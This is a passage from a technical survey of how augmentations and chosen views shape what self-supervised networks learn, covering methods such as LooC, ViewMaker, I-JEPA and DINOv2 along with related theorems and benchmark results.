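| Representation invariant to it | 86.3% | 86.1% |
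| Half sensitive, half invariant | 91.3% | 91.1% |

The same transformation can thus add about 2 points or subtract more than 5, depending on how the trainer uses it. The last row is evidence against splitting a representation between the two, but it may not apply to LooC, because LooC's spaces share a backbone and this test divided the backbone's output. On ImageNet, rotation prediction brought smaller gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points for three methods after 100 epochs. After 800 epochs, it raised SimCLR from 71.9% to 72.5%. It increased computing time by about 20%.

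Learning to recognise rotations helps a network to name objects, even though turning a dog upside down does not change its category. To tell which way up a photograph is, the network has to recognise things like heads, legs and sky. This works because people usually take photographs with the camera upright. A satellite image or a picture of cells may have no right way up for the network to recognise.

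Dangovski and colleagues noticed that the transformations they wanted the network to detect all disturb some regularity in the data, and they applied this rule to photonic crystals, materials with a repeating structure that controls light. The task was to predict a physical property that stays exactly the same when the pattern is rotated or shifted. In one dataset, every shape was centred, and the network learned to detect shifts of half a cell. This lowered the prediction error from 0.987% to 0.974%, while adding the same shifts to SimCLR's augmentations raised it to 0.999%. The ordering was the same in a second dataset, which used mirror-symmetric patterns and rotations. The differences are very small, but they suggest that a designer can't choose invariances just by asking which changes leave the answer the same.

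### Different invariances at different depths

Zhang and Ma kept all the usual augmentations but limited how much of the network each one affects. They divided the backbone into four stages and made a separate pair of views for each. The pair for the first stage uses crops and colour distortion. The second adds greyscale, the third blur, and the fourth horizontal flips. Each stage has its own agreement loss, so every stage learns invariance to crops and colour distortion, but only the deepest learns invariance to flips.

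They also gave the projection head the settings used to make each view. The head can then compensate for colour changes, which puts less pressure on the backbone to discard colour. To test this, they trained classifiers to estimate how much two views differed in colour distortion, on a ten-level scale. Accuracy from the backbone's output was 25.0% when the head was trained without the settings and 65.3% when it was trained with them.

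Both changes together raised SimSiam's accuracy from 32.1% to 38.1% on iNaturalist and from 38.8% to 42.2% on birds. On ImageNet, the dataset used for training, accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.1%. In smaller experiments on ImageNet-100, the staged losses alone raised SimSiam's accuracy from 63.9% to 66.2%, the settings alone raised it to 66.4%, and both together raised it to 67.1%, so their benefits largely overlap.

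The effect of adding rotation again depends on depth. Adding it to ordinary SimSiam lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 63.9% to 61.3%. In Zhang and Ma's method, adding rotation only at the deepest stage lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 67.1% to 66.2% but raised flower classification accuracy from 83.6% to 84.7%. When they added it from the first stage onwards, ImageNet-100 accuracy fell to 60.9%.

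### Microscope images and radio signals

Researchers chose the standard augmentations largely for their results on ImageNet, so they may not suit other kinds of data. Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, tested these augmentations on about 135,000 microscope images of zebrafish embryos. The task was to sort the embryos into ten groups, including normal embryos, dead embryos and several kinds of abnormal development. They used SwAV, which trains a network to assign two views of an image to the same learned cluster.

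One experiment started with random crops and added one augmentation at a time. The first few additions improved the results a lot, later ones helped very little, and some made the results worse. The best combination depended on whether the representation was tested with a nearest-neighbour, linear or nonlinear classifier, even though the images and labels stayed the same.

The learned representations grouped the images mainly by which of two microscopes had taken them. Both views of an image come from the same microscope, and the augmentations evidently left enough of its characteristic look for the network to use. Like the blood vessels in CytoNet's images of brain tissue, this cue would surprise a designer thinking of ordinary photographs. Embryos from one microscope still separated reasonably well by type, and a linear classifier reached 86.4% overall. The network also outperformed a supervised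 one, 81.3% to 75.9%, on a simpler three-way task with images from a third microscope.

A SwAV network trained only on ImageNet reached 53.9% on the embryos. That gap shows how much the training images matter, but it can't separate their effect from that of the augmentations.

Radio signals can't be recoloured or cropped like images, so they need other augmentations. In *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning*, Kanu, Eshaghbeigi and Abou-Zeid (2025) recorded signals with four antennas and trained a version of MoCo with two augmentations adapted from earlier wireless research. One randomly silences some antennas, and the other blanks out stretches of time. They then used the same encoder to estimate the direction a signal came from and to recognise how the transmitter had encoded its data.

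These augmentations seem well suited to both tasks. A signal's direction shows up in small timing differences between antennas, and silencing one antenna leaves the differences between the others intact. Adding separate random timing errors to each antenna would damage that information. With the encoder frozen, the average error in direction was 4.28°, against 8.93° for an encoder with random weights, and accuracy in recognising the encoding was 99.38%, against 92.16%. After fine-tuning, the encoder did only marginally better than a supervised network. None of these comparisons shows how much the choice of augmentations contributed, and recognising the encoding was evidently easy, since even a random encoder did well.

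### What the designer still has to choose

Dangovski and colleagues compare transformations to levers that a designer sets for either invariance or sensitivity. The best settings depend on the downstream task, and the researchers leave learning those settings to future work. The other remedies also have settings to choose.

| Method | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|
| LooC | Which augmentations get their own space |
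| AugSelf | Which settings the network predicts |
| Equivariant training | Which transformations to detect and which to ignore |
| Zhang and Ma | The order in which augmentations enter the network |

These choices have large effects. Lee and colleagues trained some networks to predict only one kind of augmentation setting, with no agreement loss. Predicting colour gave 54.42% accuracy on flowers, and predicting crops gave 38.21%. Predicting blur (17.20%) or flips (13.04%) gave lower accuracy than an untrained network (26.06%). In Zhang and Ma's method, introducing colour distortion last instead of first lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 67.1% to 64.5%.

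Still, the remedies can reduce the harm from a poor choice of augmentations. Adding rotation to SimSiam's augmentations lowered its CIFAR-100 score by 4.66 points. The drop was only 0.37 points when AugSelf predicted the crop, colour and rotation settings, and 1.38 points when it predicted only crop and colour. A network can thus gain some protection even against a transformation whose settings it was not trained to predict.

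A single augmentation setting may not suit every image in a dataset. In *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances*, Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2023) point out that a yellow leaf is still a leaf when turned green, but the same change turns a lemon into a lime. Their method, InstaAug, trains a second network to choose a suitable range of transformations for each image. The training objective rewards correct predictions but also requires the transformations to stay varied, so the network can't avoid mistakes by barely changing the images. The designer still chooses the types of transformation and sets limits on their variety. In the classification version, labels determine which changes go too far, so labelled data replaces part of the designer's judgement.

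LooC++ also uses labels, but only after the representation has been trained. Xiao and colleagues trained it with colour, rotation and texture augmentations, then trained linear classifiers on different combinations of its spaces, using clean ImageNet-100 photographs. They used the corrupted photographs only for testing.

| Spaces given to the classifier | ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | Corrupted photographs |
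|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant space only | 78.5% | 38.5% | 48.0% |
| With colour space | 79.7% | 42.9% | 47.1% |
| With rotation space | 81.5% | 41.4% | 52.6% |
| With texture space | 80.3% | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| All four | 82.2% | 45.9% | 48.0% |

On ImageNet-100 and iNaturalist, the classifier did best with all four spaces, so nobody had to decide in advance which information mattered. But the classifier needs enough labels to separate the useful features from the rest. In the earlier flower test, with five labelled photographs per species, LooC++ scored 68.1%, while LooC's smaller representation scored 70.9%.

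The labels also have to come from conditions like those in which people will use the classifier. Texture is a strong cue in clean photographs, so the classifier learned to rely on the texture space. As a result, its accuracy on corrupted photographs fell by 3.9 points. Someone who expected corrupted photographs would have had to exclude that space by hand.

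## What the theorems say views do and do not settle

Experiments show that views strongly affect what a network learns, but they can't show whether the views alone determine the result. Since 2021, researchers have proved several theorems about this question, each under assumptions about the data, the augmentations or the network. Some of those assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

### Content and style

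*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) presents an early theorem. It models an image as a fixed function of hidden numbers, divided into content c, which augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change. Augmentation changes some of the style numbers, and the same function then produces the second view.

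Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that training can recover the content up to an invertible map, meaning that the representation contains all of the content and nothing else, though perhaps in a different arrangement. For ordinary encoders, the objective must reward both agreement between views and high entropy, which means spreading the outputs out widely. An output that depended on style would sometimes differ between the two views, and one that ignored part of the content could spread out further by including it. InfoNCE roughly rewards both agreement and entropy, so they see the theorem as a justification for methods like SimCLR.

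The theorem requires that all the hidden numbers behind an image can always be recovered from it, and that those numbers vary continuously. It allows content and style to be related, and even allows content to cause style. If bananas are usually yellow, for example, a classifier can often guess the colour from a representation that contains only the shape.

A designer can't use the theorem to judge whether an augmentation is good, because anything an augmentation may change counts as style. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, give the example of a crop that cuts a tumour out of a medical image. The presence of the tumour is then part of the style, and the theorem predicts a representation that leaves it out.

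A property counts as style even if it changes only occasionally between views. This conflicts with the earlier example, where the trainer redraws the shape in half of the pairs and a sufficient encoder had to keep the shape because it still helped to predict the other view. Under the content and style theorem, the encoder should drop the shape, because depending on it makes some pairs disagree. The results differ because a sufficient encoder must preserve every statistical link between the views, whereas the theorem's ideal encoder must represent both views identically.

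### The augmentation graph

An invertible map can also scramble the content so thoroughly that a linear classifier can't recover it. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for linear classifiers. They define a graph whose nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce from any natural image, including images outside the training set. An edge joins two views if the same image could produce both, and its weight is the probability of drawing that pair.

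Two photographs of French bulldogs may look very different and share no view, but a sequence of other bulldog photographs, each similar to the next, can connect them. Such connections should be rare between photographs of dogs and photographs of cats.

The training loss is

−2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

where x and x⁺ are a positive pair, x and x⁻ are independently drawn views, and the dot multiplies two representations number by number and adds the results. HaoChen and colleagues prove that minimising this loss amounts to spectral clustering, a classical way to find groups of nodes with many links inside each group and few between groups.

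Suppose there are only four photographs, all equally likely. A and B show dogs, and C and D show cats. Each photograph produces one of two views with equal probability.

| View | Photographs that produce it | Best representation with two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1.41, 0) |
| 2 | A and B | (1.41, 0) |
| 3 | B | (1.41, 0) |
| 4 | C | (0, 1.41) |
| 5 | C and D | (0, 1.41) |
| 6 | D | (0, 1.41) |

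Views 1 and 3 never come from the same photograph, but they get the same representation because both are linked to view 2. The dot product of a positive pair is always 2, so the first term of the loss is −4. Independent views fall in the same cluster half the time, which makes the second term 2. The total is −2, the lowest possible loss for a representation of two numbers. Every other solution is a rotation or reflection of this one, so a linear classifier can always separate the dogs from the cats.

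Now suppose that views 3 and 4 are the same patch of grass, which both B and C can produce. This connects the two clusters. In the best representation, up to rotation, one number is the same for every view, and the other is proportional to 1.41, 1, 0, −1, −1.41 from view 1 through the grass to view 6. A linear classifier can still separate the remaining dog and cat views, but the grass lies exactly on the boundary.

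The theorem generalizes this idea. It assumes that few edges join different categories, that the graph has a limited number of loosely connected clusters, and that the representation has more dimensions than the graph has clusters. A linear classifier can then achieve a small error, and the number of labelled examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

The size requirement matters even in the example. If the representation of the original six views has only one number, giving every view the value 1 produces a loss of −1 but doesn't separate dogs from cats. Giving dogs 1.41 and cats 0 separates them perfectly and produces the same loss.

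The guarantee applies only to tasks whose categories follow the clusters. In the running example of shape, colour and background, redrawing the colour in both views puts all eight colour versions of a scene into one cluster, so the guarantee doesn't cover naming colours.

Esser and colleagues add that researchers have not shown that the graph of the training images resembles the graph of all possible images. They also know of no tight error bounds from this approach.

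More recent theory asks how much data the method needs. Waida and Kanamori (2026), in *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?*, study the same loss as a way to estimate

p(x,x′) / (p(x)p(x′))

The best InfoNCE score is proportional to the same ratio. Waida and Kanamori prove that, as the number of training pairs grows, suitable versions of the method learn smooth ratios almost as fast as any method could. Learning is faster still when the augmentation process that generates the pairs has a sufficiently simple structure.

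They assume that any two views have some minimum probability density of forming a positive pair, so every part of the graph is connected, however weakly. Their result also covers only how accurately the ratio is estimated, so if the augmentations pair the wrong images, more data gives a more accurate estimate of those wrong relationships.

### When views of different images never overlap

If no two images can produce the same view, the graph has a separate cluster for every image, so it contains no information about which images belong together. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that an apparently ideal augmentation can have this problem.

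In one example, each input is a long list of entries that are either 1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. The augmentation multiplies all the other entries by the same random number between 0 and 1. This changes only information irrelevant to the label and preserves every entry's sign, so a network can recover the original input from any view, and no two inputs share a view.

Saunshi and colleagues compared two hand-constructed solutions with several trained models. An MLP here is a small nonlinear network, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

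| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Good solution, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Bad solution, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% (chance) |
| MLP | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| MLP with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear model has the highest loss but by far the best accuracy of the trained models. A linear function can't calculate an entry's sign, so if it uses the shrunken entries, its outputs for the two views differ. It does better by ignoring them. The MLP is flexible enough to undo some of the shrinking and use irrelevant entries to tell inputs apart. Weight decay raised its accuracy by 15 points while hardly changing the loss.

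They also prove more generally that when augmentations of different inputs never overlap, no useful guarantee can follow from the augmentations and the loss value alone. Some solutions with the lowest possible loss are useless for the downstream task, so the architecture and training procedure must help to select a good one. The earlier shuffling argument covered only training without augmentations, and this result extends the problem to augmentations that look sensible.

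The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, not that training will find them. The paper's guarantee of good performance covers only linear representations, so it doesn't explain which solution a large image network will learn. But in the paper's experiments with images and text, different architectures could also perform very differently downstream with the same augmentations and similar losses. The paper concludes that views of different inputs don't overlap enough in practice to explain the success of contrastive learning.

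### Building augmentations for a chosen representation

A designer could also start with a desired representation and look for augmentations that produce it. Esser and colleagues summarise a theorem showing that this is possible under certain conditions. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) gives the original proof, which covers the spectral contrastive loss, Barlow Twins and VICReg, another loss without negatives.

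The theorem has these conditions:

- The model is a kernel model. A fixed function φ turns an input into a list of features, which may be infinitely long, and training adjusts only a linear map from those features to the representation.
- The kernel matrix K, which contains the dot products between the features of all the training inputs, has full rank. With a Gaussian kernel, this is true whenever the inputs are distinct.
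- The target representation is a linear combination of dot products with the training inputs' features, and none of its output numbers is redundant.
- Training finds the solution with the smallest weights among those that minimise the loss.
- The augmentation changes the features φ(x), and need not correspond to any possible change in the image itself.

The model then learns the target up to an invertible linear map and a shift, which make no difference to linear evaluation.

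For the spectral contrastive loss, write the training inputs' features as the columns of a matrix Φ, and the target as SΦᵀφ(x), where S is a matrix of coefficients. The augmentation multiplies φ(x) by

ΦSᵀ(SKSᵀ)⁻¹SΦᵀ

The augmentation is a projection that keeps the directions the target uses and removes all others. For example, suppose each input has two features, a and b, and the target is a. The projection turns (a, b) into (a, 0), and the model can give these two inputs the same output only by ignoring b. A single augmentation is enough, even for a complicated target. The Barlow Twins version uses a different formula.

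Feigin and colleagues tested the theorem on 10,000 handwritten digits, with the representation from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the target. They measured how far the learned representation was from the target after the best possible rotation. In further tests with two target networks and three image datasets, the average distance was between 0.14 and 0.7, compared with 120 for random representations. These results strongly support the theorem in the setting it covers.

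The theorem is less useful as a design method, because the designer needs to know the target representation in advance. Feigin and colleagues used an approximation to turn the altered features back into images. The resulting images look very different from the original digits and differ between kernels, so the best augmentation for a given representation depends on the model that will learn it.

It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to ordinary neural networks. When a network learns its own features, the target can still minimise the loss, but other solutions may too. Esser and colleagues describe a proof that very wide networks with one hidden layer behave like kernel models when trained with Barlow Twins, if certain conditions hold at the start of training. For one simple contrastive loss, however, the network's outputs grow without limit and the comparison with kernel models no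 longer holds.

### Competition among shared features

A network with limited capacity may be able to encode only some of the information that the views share. In the running example, redrawing the colour leaves 1 bit of shape and 4 bits of background. Suppose the encoder can output only 2 bits.

| What the encoder keeps | Information shared by the outputs | Name the shape | Name the background |
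|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and 1 bit of background | 2 bits | 100% | 12.5% |
| 2 bits of background | 2 bits | 50% (chance) | 25% |

Both encoders sort the views into four equally common groups and always put a positive pair in the same group, so with the best score function they have the same InfoNCE loss for any number of candidates. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to sort the 32 combinations of shape and background into four groups of eight, and all of them give the same loss. Most don't correspond to any property a person would name.

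In practice, networks tend to learn the easiest features first. Chen, Luo and Li (2021) found that easily learned features can suppress others that the views also share, as the background suppressed the digit in Colourful Moving-MNIST. Robinson and colleagues (2021) studied the related problem of shortcut solutions in contrastive learning and proposed a remedy, which Saunshi and colleagues describe as a better augmentation strategy. Saunshi and colleagues instead examine how the choice of model can avoid shortcuts.

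*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) analyses the competition in a simple linear model. Each input has several features, and augmentation preserves some better than others. The model learns a separate detector for each feature, adds up how well the two views match on each one, and uses the total to pick a view's true partner from a batch.

If the model gives the true partner a probability p, the loss is −log p. Its slope with respect to the true partner's score is −(1 − p), so the training signal weakens as p approaches 1. If an easy feature already makes p equal to 0.99, the slope's magnitude is only 0.01. Adding noise to that feature might reduce p to 0.5 and increase the magnitude to 0.5, which gives the other features much more influence on training. Tamkin and colleagues show that noise in the easiest feature can make the model learn other features faster.

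This can happen even if the model has room for every feature. The 2-bit encoder can't keep everything, whereas the linear model has a detector for each feature, but training some of them may do little to reduce the loss. A larger network might therefore solve the encoder's problem but not the linear model's.

### Augmentations that damage the label

Tamkin and colleagues argue that augmentations can help by making shortcuts unreliable, even when they also damage information needed for a task. They call this feature dropout. It offers another explanation for why colour distortion works so well against the colour-histogram shortcut. The distortion may mainly help the network learn other features, and need not make it ignore colour completely.

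Researchers who wanted complete invariance to hue could turn every image grey, but they usually don't, because many tasks need colour. Complete invariance to brightness would be worse. Repeated brightness changes can turn any image black, so an encoder invariant to all such changes would have to give every image the same representation. Common augmentations therefore don't always meet the content and style theorem's requirement that some information survives every change.

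To test feature dropout, they placed coloured shapes, digits or letters over CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained SimCLR for 200 epochs, either with its usual augmentations or with ViewMaker, the adversarially trained view generator. Separate linear classifiers then identified the object in the photograph and the added symbol.

| Training images | Object, usual augmentations | Object, ViewMaker | Symbol, usual augmentations | Symbol, ViewMaker |
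|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 86.2% | 84.5% | n/a | n/a |
| With shapes | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With digits | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| With letters | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

ViewMaker often made the added symbols hard to identify by drawing over them. For example, it added pixels to digits and drew letter-like marks over letters. Networks trained on its views still learned to recognise the symbols at least as well as networks trained with the usual augmentations. When the symbols were digits, ViewMaker also improved object recognition by 10.5 points.

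These results make sense if a symbol survives in enough of the views. Tamkin and colleagues altered each image 1,200 times and found that ViewMaker tended either to destroy the symbol or to leave it readable, so the network could use the symbol to match some pairs but not all. This fits the earlier argument about partly redrawn shapes better than the content and style theorem, which predicts that the network would discard the symbol as style.

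A similar pattern appeared in recordings of spoken digits with background noise. With ViewMaker, linear classifiers identified 60.8% of the digits and 97.0% of the background sounds. With an augmentation that masks bands of frequency and time, they identified 47.2% of the background sounds and only 10.1% of the digits, which is about chance. When the training recordings contained only speech, the same augmentation gave 97.0% accuracy on digits, compared with 92.4% for ViewMaker.

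ViewMaker did slightly worse than the usual augmentations on plain photographs and on speech alone, and its advantage appeared mainly when two kinds of information competed. The comparison doesn't prove that feature dropout caused the improvement, because ViewMaker differs from the usual augmentations in many ways. A more direct test would keep the usual augmentations and randomly hide only the added symbol, with different probabilities. Adding digits still lowered ViewMaker's object accuracy from 84.5% to 69.3%, so feature dropout didn't remove the competition completely.

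*Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (Lee, 2025) gives a reason to preserve labels instead. Lee starts with a supervised objective that pulls each image towards the average representation of its category and away from the nearest other category. The category average can't be computed without labels, so Lee replaces it with the average representation of the image's own augmented views. Further approximations lead to a loss very similar to InfoNCE.

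The difference between the two averages is called prototype representation bias. Lee added and removed transformations from SimCLR's augmentations on ImageNet and found that sets with lower bias tended to give higher accuracy. This could help explain why some augmentations work better than others, but a designer needs category labels to measure the bias. The derivation also assumes that augmentation never changes an image's category and that all categories are equally common.

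Lee's and Tamkin's results don't directly contradict each other. Lee measured performance on a single task, naming ImageNet categories, while Tamkin and colleagues wanted one representation to serve two competing tasks. An augmentation that hides a digit may increase the bias for naming digits and still help the network learn the photograph behind it.

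## Agreement without hand-designed augmentations

The standard image augmentations are hard to apply to other data. A heart recording, for example, has no hue to change. Some later methods therefore hide part of the input and train a network to predict it. Others use pairs that already exist, such as a photograph and its caption, or train a second network to make the views. Another approach is to remove augmentations from a large model's training to see how many are needed.

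### Predicting what is hidden

Masking hides part of an input from the network. A masked autoencoder (MAE) then reconstructs the missing pixels, including fine detail that few tasks need. The 2022 method data2vec predicts representations instead. A slowly updated copy of the network processes the complete input, and the network predicts the copy's output for each hidden part from the masked input. Since this does not require image-specific augmentations such as cropping or colour changes, the same method works on images, speech and text.

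*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) develops the idea for images in a method called I-JEPA. The method uses vision transformers, networks that divide an image into a grid of small patches and output a list of numbers for each patch.

1. Pass the whole image through the target encoder to get a representation of every patch.
2. Choose four rectangular target blocks at random, each covering 15% to 20% of the image. The blocks may overlap.
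3. Choose a context block covering 85% to 100% of the image, and cut out everything that overlaps a target block. This leaves about a quarter of the patches on average.
4. Pass only those remaining patches through the context encoder.
5. Give a smaller network, the predictor, the context encoder's output and the position of one target block. It predicts the representation of every patch in that block. Repeat this for the other three blocks.
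6. Adjust the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the prediction error, then move the target encoder's weights slightly towards the context encoder's.

With M target blocks, the loss is

(1/M) × sum over blocks and their patches of ‖ŝ − s‖²

where s is the target encoder's output for a patch and ŝ is the prediction. A constant output would satisfy this loss, as it would in BYOL. I-JEPA also relies on a slowly moving target to avoid that solution.

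The two views are a visible part and a hidden part of the same photograph. Suppose the visible part includes the red bonnet of a car and the hidden part, the target, contains its roof. The roof is probably red too, so the network can predict it better by representing colour. SimCLR's colour distortion would make the bonnet's colour a poor guide to the roof's. Position also works differently, because the predictor receives the target's location and the encoder doesn't have to represent both parts alike. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes this as prediction in one direction, in contrast to a symmetric comparison of views.

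Some hidden details are impossible to guess, such as the exact arrangement of leaves on a tree. A network that predicts pixels is penalised for every such detail it gets wrong, while I-JEPA's target encoder can leave them out. Replacing the representation targets with pixels lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers trained with 1% of ImageNet's labels from 66.9% to 40.7%, even though the pixel-predicting network trained for longer.

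The researchers also trained a separate image generator to turn predictions into pictures. The pictures consistently showed the right object part, such as the back of a bird, in the right pose, but their fine detail and backgrounds varied. The predictions evidently carried information about the object part but little about fine detail or background.

### Choosing the masks

I-JEPA needs no list of colour changes, but someone still has to choose the masks. With a smaller network, again tested with 1% of the labels, predicting four target blocks gave 54.2% accuracy. Hiding one large block gave 20.2%, hiding random patches gave 17.6%, and predicting three quarters of the image from the remaining quarter gave 15.5%.

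The size of the target blocks mattered almost as much:

| Share of the image in each target block | 7.5–20% | 10–20% | 12.5–20% | 15–20% | 20–25% | 20–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 38.9% | 33.6% |

The curve resembles the reverse U that Tian and colleagues found when they moved two patches apart. A network can probably fill a small gap from nearby edges and textures, similar cues to those the patch-position network used before Doersch and colleagues separated the patches. Larger targets prevent this, but they also leave less context, so the table doesn't separate the two effects. Context does affect accuracy, which fell from 54.2% to 31.2% when the minimum size of the context block was lowered from 85% to 40% of the image.

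The timing of the masking also matters. I-JEPA's target encoder processes the whole image before the target blocks are selected, so each target can include information about its surroundings. In a larger network, giving the target encoder only the block lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 56.1%.

### What masking keeps

The table compares three masking methods with DINO and iBOT, which train a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself across augmented crops. iBOT also predicts masked patches, and DINOv2 builds on it. All scores come from linear evaluation. The last two columns use artificial scenes of simple objects.

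| Method | Hand-designed augmentations | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 (species) | Counting objects | Judging distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data2vec | No | 77.3% | 28.1% | 85.3% | 71.3% |
| MAE | No | 77.2% | 32.9% | 90.5% | 72.4% |
| I-JEPA | No | 79.3% | 47.6% | 86.7% | 72.4% |
| DINO | Yes | 80.1% | 55.9% | 86.6% | 53.4% |
| iBOT | Yes | 81.0% | 57.3% | 85.7% | 62.8% |

The three methods without hand-designed augmentations all score between 71% and 73% on distance, well above the other two. A likely reason is that the other two train on resized crops, which show the same object at different sizes. Training for agreement across these crops discourages the network from representing apparent size, which is a cue to distance. There is no similar gap on counting.

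DINO and iBOT beat I-JEPA by at least 8 points at naming species, even though I-JEPA's network is the largest of the three. I-JEPA reached 50.5% after training on ImageNet-22k, which has about 14 million photographs, and a still larger network trained on the same data reached 55.3%, nearly matching DINO. On ImageNet itself, I-JEPA reached 81.1% with higher-resolution images, about the same as iBOT.

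Masking also transfers to data that has no good set of known augmentations. For example, *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses I-JEPA as part of a model of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity.

### Captions and neighbours as views

A photograph and its caption form a pair of views without any augmentation. CLIP (2021) trains an image encoder and a text encoder with a contrastive loss to match photographs with their captions. The two views share whatever the caption writer mentioned. A caption may include a brand name that no crop of the picture would supply, but it rarely includes the number of windows in a building.

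Test results from Siméoni and colleagues fit this description. They compared DINOv3, which learns from views of images, with PE-core, which learns from images and captions.

| Test | DINOv3 | PE-core |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Logos (Logo-2K+) | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| Products (Products-10K) | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Oxford landmarks, hard set | 60.7 | 32.7 |
| Artworks in the Metropolitan Museum | 55.4 | 10.6 |
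| Amsterdam streets, matched with archive photographs | 56.5 | 23.1 |

PE-core does better when reading characters helps, which Siméoni and colleagues attribute to DINOv3 being trained without captions. DINOv3 does much better at recognising a particular building or painting. The models differ in their training images as well as their pairs, so captions may not explain the whole difference. The last three tests also compare representations directly, without training a classifier, so PE-core could hold more information about individual buildings than its scores reflect.

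NNCLR, a contrastive method from 2021, takes its positives from other photographs. It keeps a store of recent representations, looks up the one closest to that of the first view, and uses it as the positive for the second view, so the paired photographs share whatever made those two representations similar. A photograph of a dog may be paired with one of another dog in a different pose, a change that no crop or colour adjustment could produce.

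This is somewhat circular because the pairs depend on the network's own representations. If it grouped photographs by colour early in training, the nearest neighbours would tend to have similar colours and could reinforce the grouping. NNCLR still uses ordinary augmentations to get started, but it lost much less accuracy than SimCLR or BYOL when random crops were the only augmentation left. A neighbour's colours seldom match the original image's exactly, so the colour histogram may be a less reliable cue.

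Video offers natural pairs too, as in the tracked regions that Purushwalkam and Gupta used.

### Views made by a trained network

ViewMaker, introduced in 2020, replaces the list of transformations with a network that takes an input and random noise and outputs a change to add to the input. A fixed budget limits the total size of the change. The encoder learns to match two views made this way, while ViewMaker learns to make matching harder. Training therefore favors changes that disrupt whatever cue the encoder currently relies on.

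ViewMaker's budget limits how much the network can change an input. It serves the same purpose as invertibility in the generator that Tian and colleagues trained for InfoMin, because without a limit either network could destroy everything the views share. Two ViewMaker views share whatever survives changes within the budget. A small budget leaves easy cues in place, and a large one can erase the object, so the designer still has to choose this number, though no longer a list of augmentations.

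In the original experiments, a network trained with ViewMaker on CIFAR-10 transferred to other tasks about as well as one trained with SimCLR's augmentations. Han and colleagues later measured a large gap between the two methods on CIFAR-10 itself. ViewMaker's original gains were clearest where the standard augmentations were less developed. It beat them by about 9 percentage points on average for speech and 17 for wearable-sensor data.

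### Four versions of DINOv2

Augmentation gives the network more varied images and requires it to represent differently altered views of the same image alike. In 2024, researchers separated these two effects by training DINOv2 in four ways.

| Set-up | Colour changes | Crops resized | More varied colours | Invariance to colour required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Drawn separately for each view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
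| Shared | Drawn once, applied to all views of an image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crop + Resize | None | Yes | No | No |
| Crop | None | No | No | No |

The difference between Original and Shared measures the effect of requiring invariance, and that between Shared and Crop + Resize measures the effect of variety. Crop removes the most augmentation. It cuts out windows without randomly resizing them, so every view shows an object at the same scale.

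With enough training data, crops alone produced strong representations, though Original still scored better on ImageNet. The augmentations mattered more with less data, consistent with the earlier experiments on smaller collections. The team concluded that, at scale, augmentations help mainly by adding variety and that invariance matters less. They also warned that experiments with limited computing power can lead to very different conclusions. SimCLR's augmentation experiments, for example, were mostly short runs.

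A ViT-L, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, reached 84.0% on ImageNet in the Crop set-up after training on ImageNet-22k. The best I-JEPA model in the team's comparison, which was about twice as large but trained only on ordinary ImageNet, reached 79.3%. I-JEPA's own best result, at higher resolution, is 81.1%. A joint-embedding method can therefore do very well without colour changes, but the comparison doesn't show that cropping is better than I-JEPA's masking, because the training images and the networks both differ.

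DINOv2 still relies on chosen views, even in the Crop set-up. Training still requires agreement between different parts of a picture, and the model also predicts masked patches. People chose both operations, as well as the photographs in ImageNet-22k.

The results may also depend on DINOv2's objective. With crops alone, SimCLR lost about twice as much accuracy as BYOL. Like BYOL's loss, DINOv2's main losses use no negatives, and predicting masked patches encourages the network to represent more than overall colour. Training SimCLR in the four set-ups on ImageNet-22k would show whether a large dataset can weaken the colour-histogram shortcut on its own.

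Applying the same augmentation to every view isn't a completely neutral control either. If every view of a photograph gets the same colour change, training no longer requires invariance to that change, but the views also have one more thing in common. Xiao and colleagues ran into a related problem when they rotated both views by the same angle.

In *From SRA to Self-Flow*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated similar effects in image generation. Self-Flow, a method for training models to turn noise into images, adds more noise to some parts of an image than to others. Its developers thought this helped because the model learned to infer the noisier parts from the cleaner ones. Jiang and colleagues kept the uneven noise but prevented parts with different noise levels from exchanging information.

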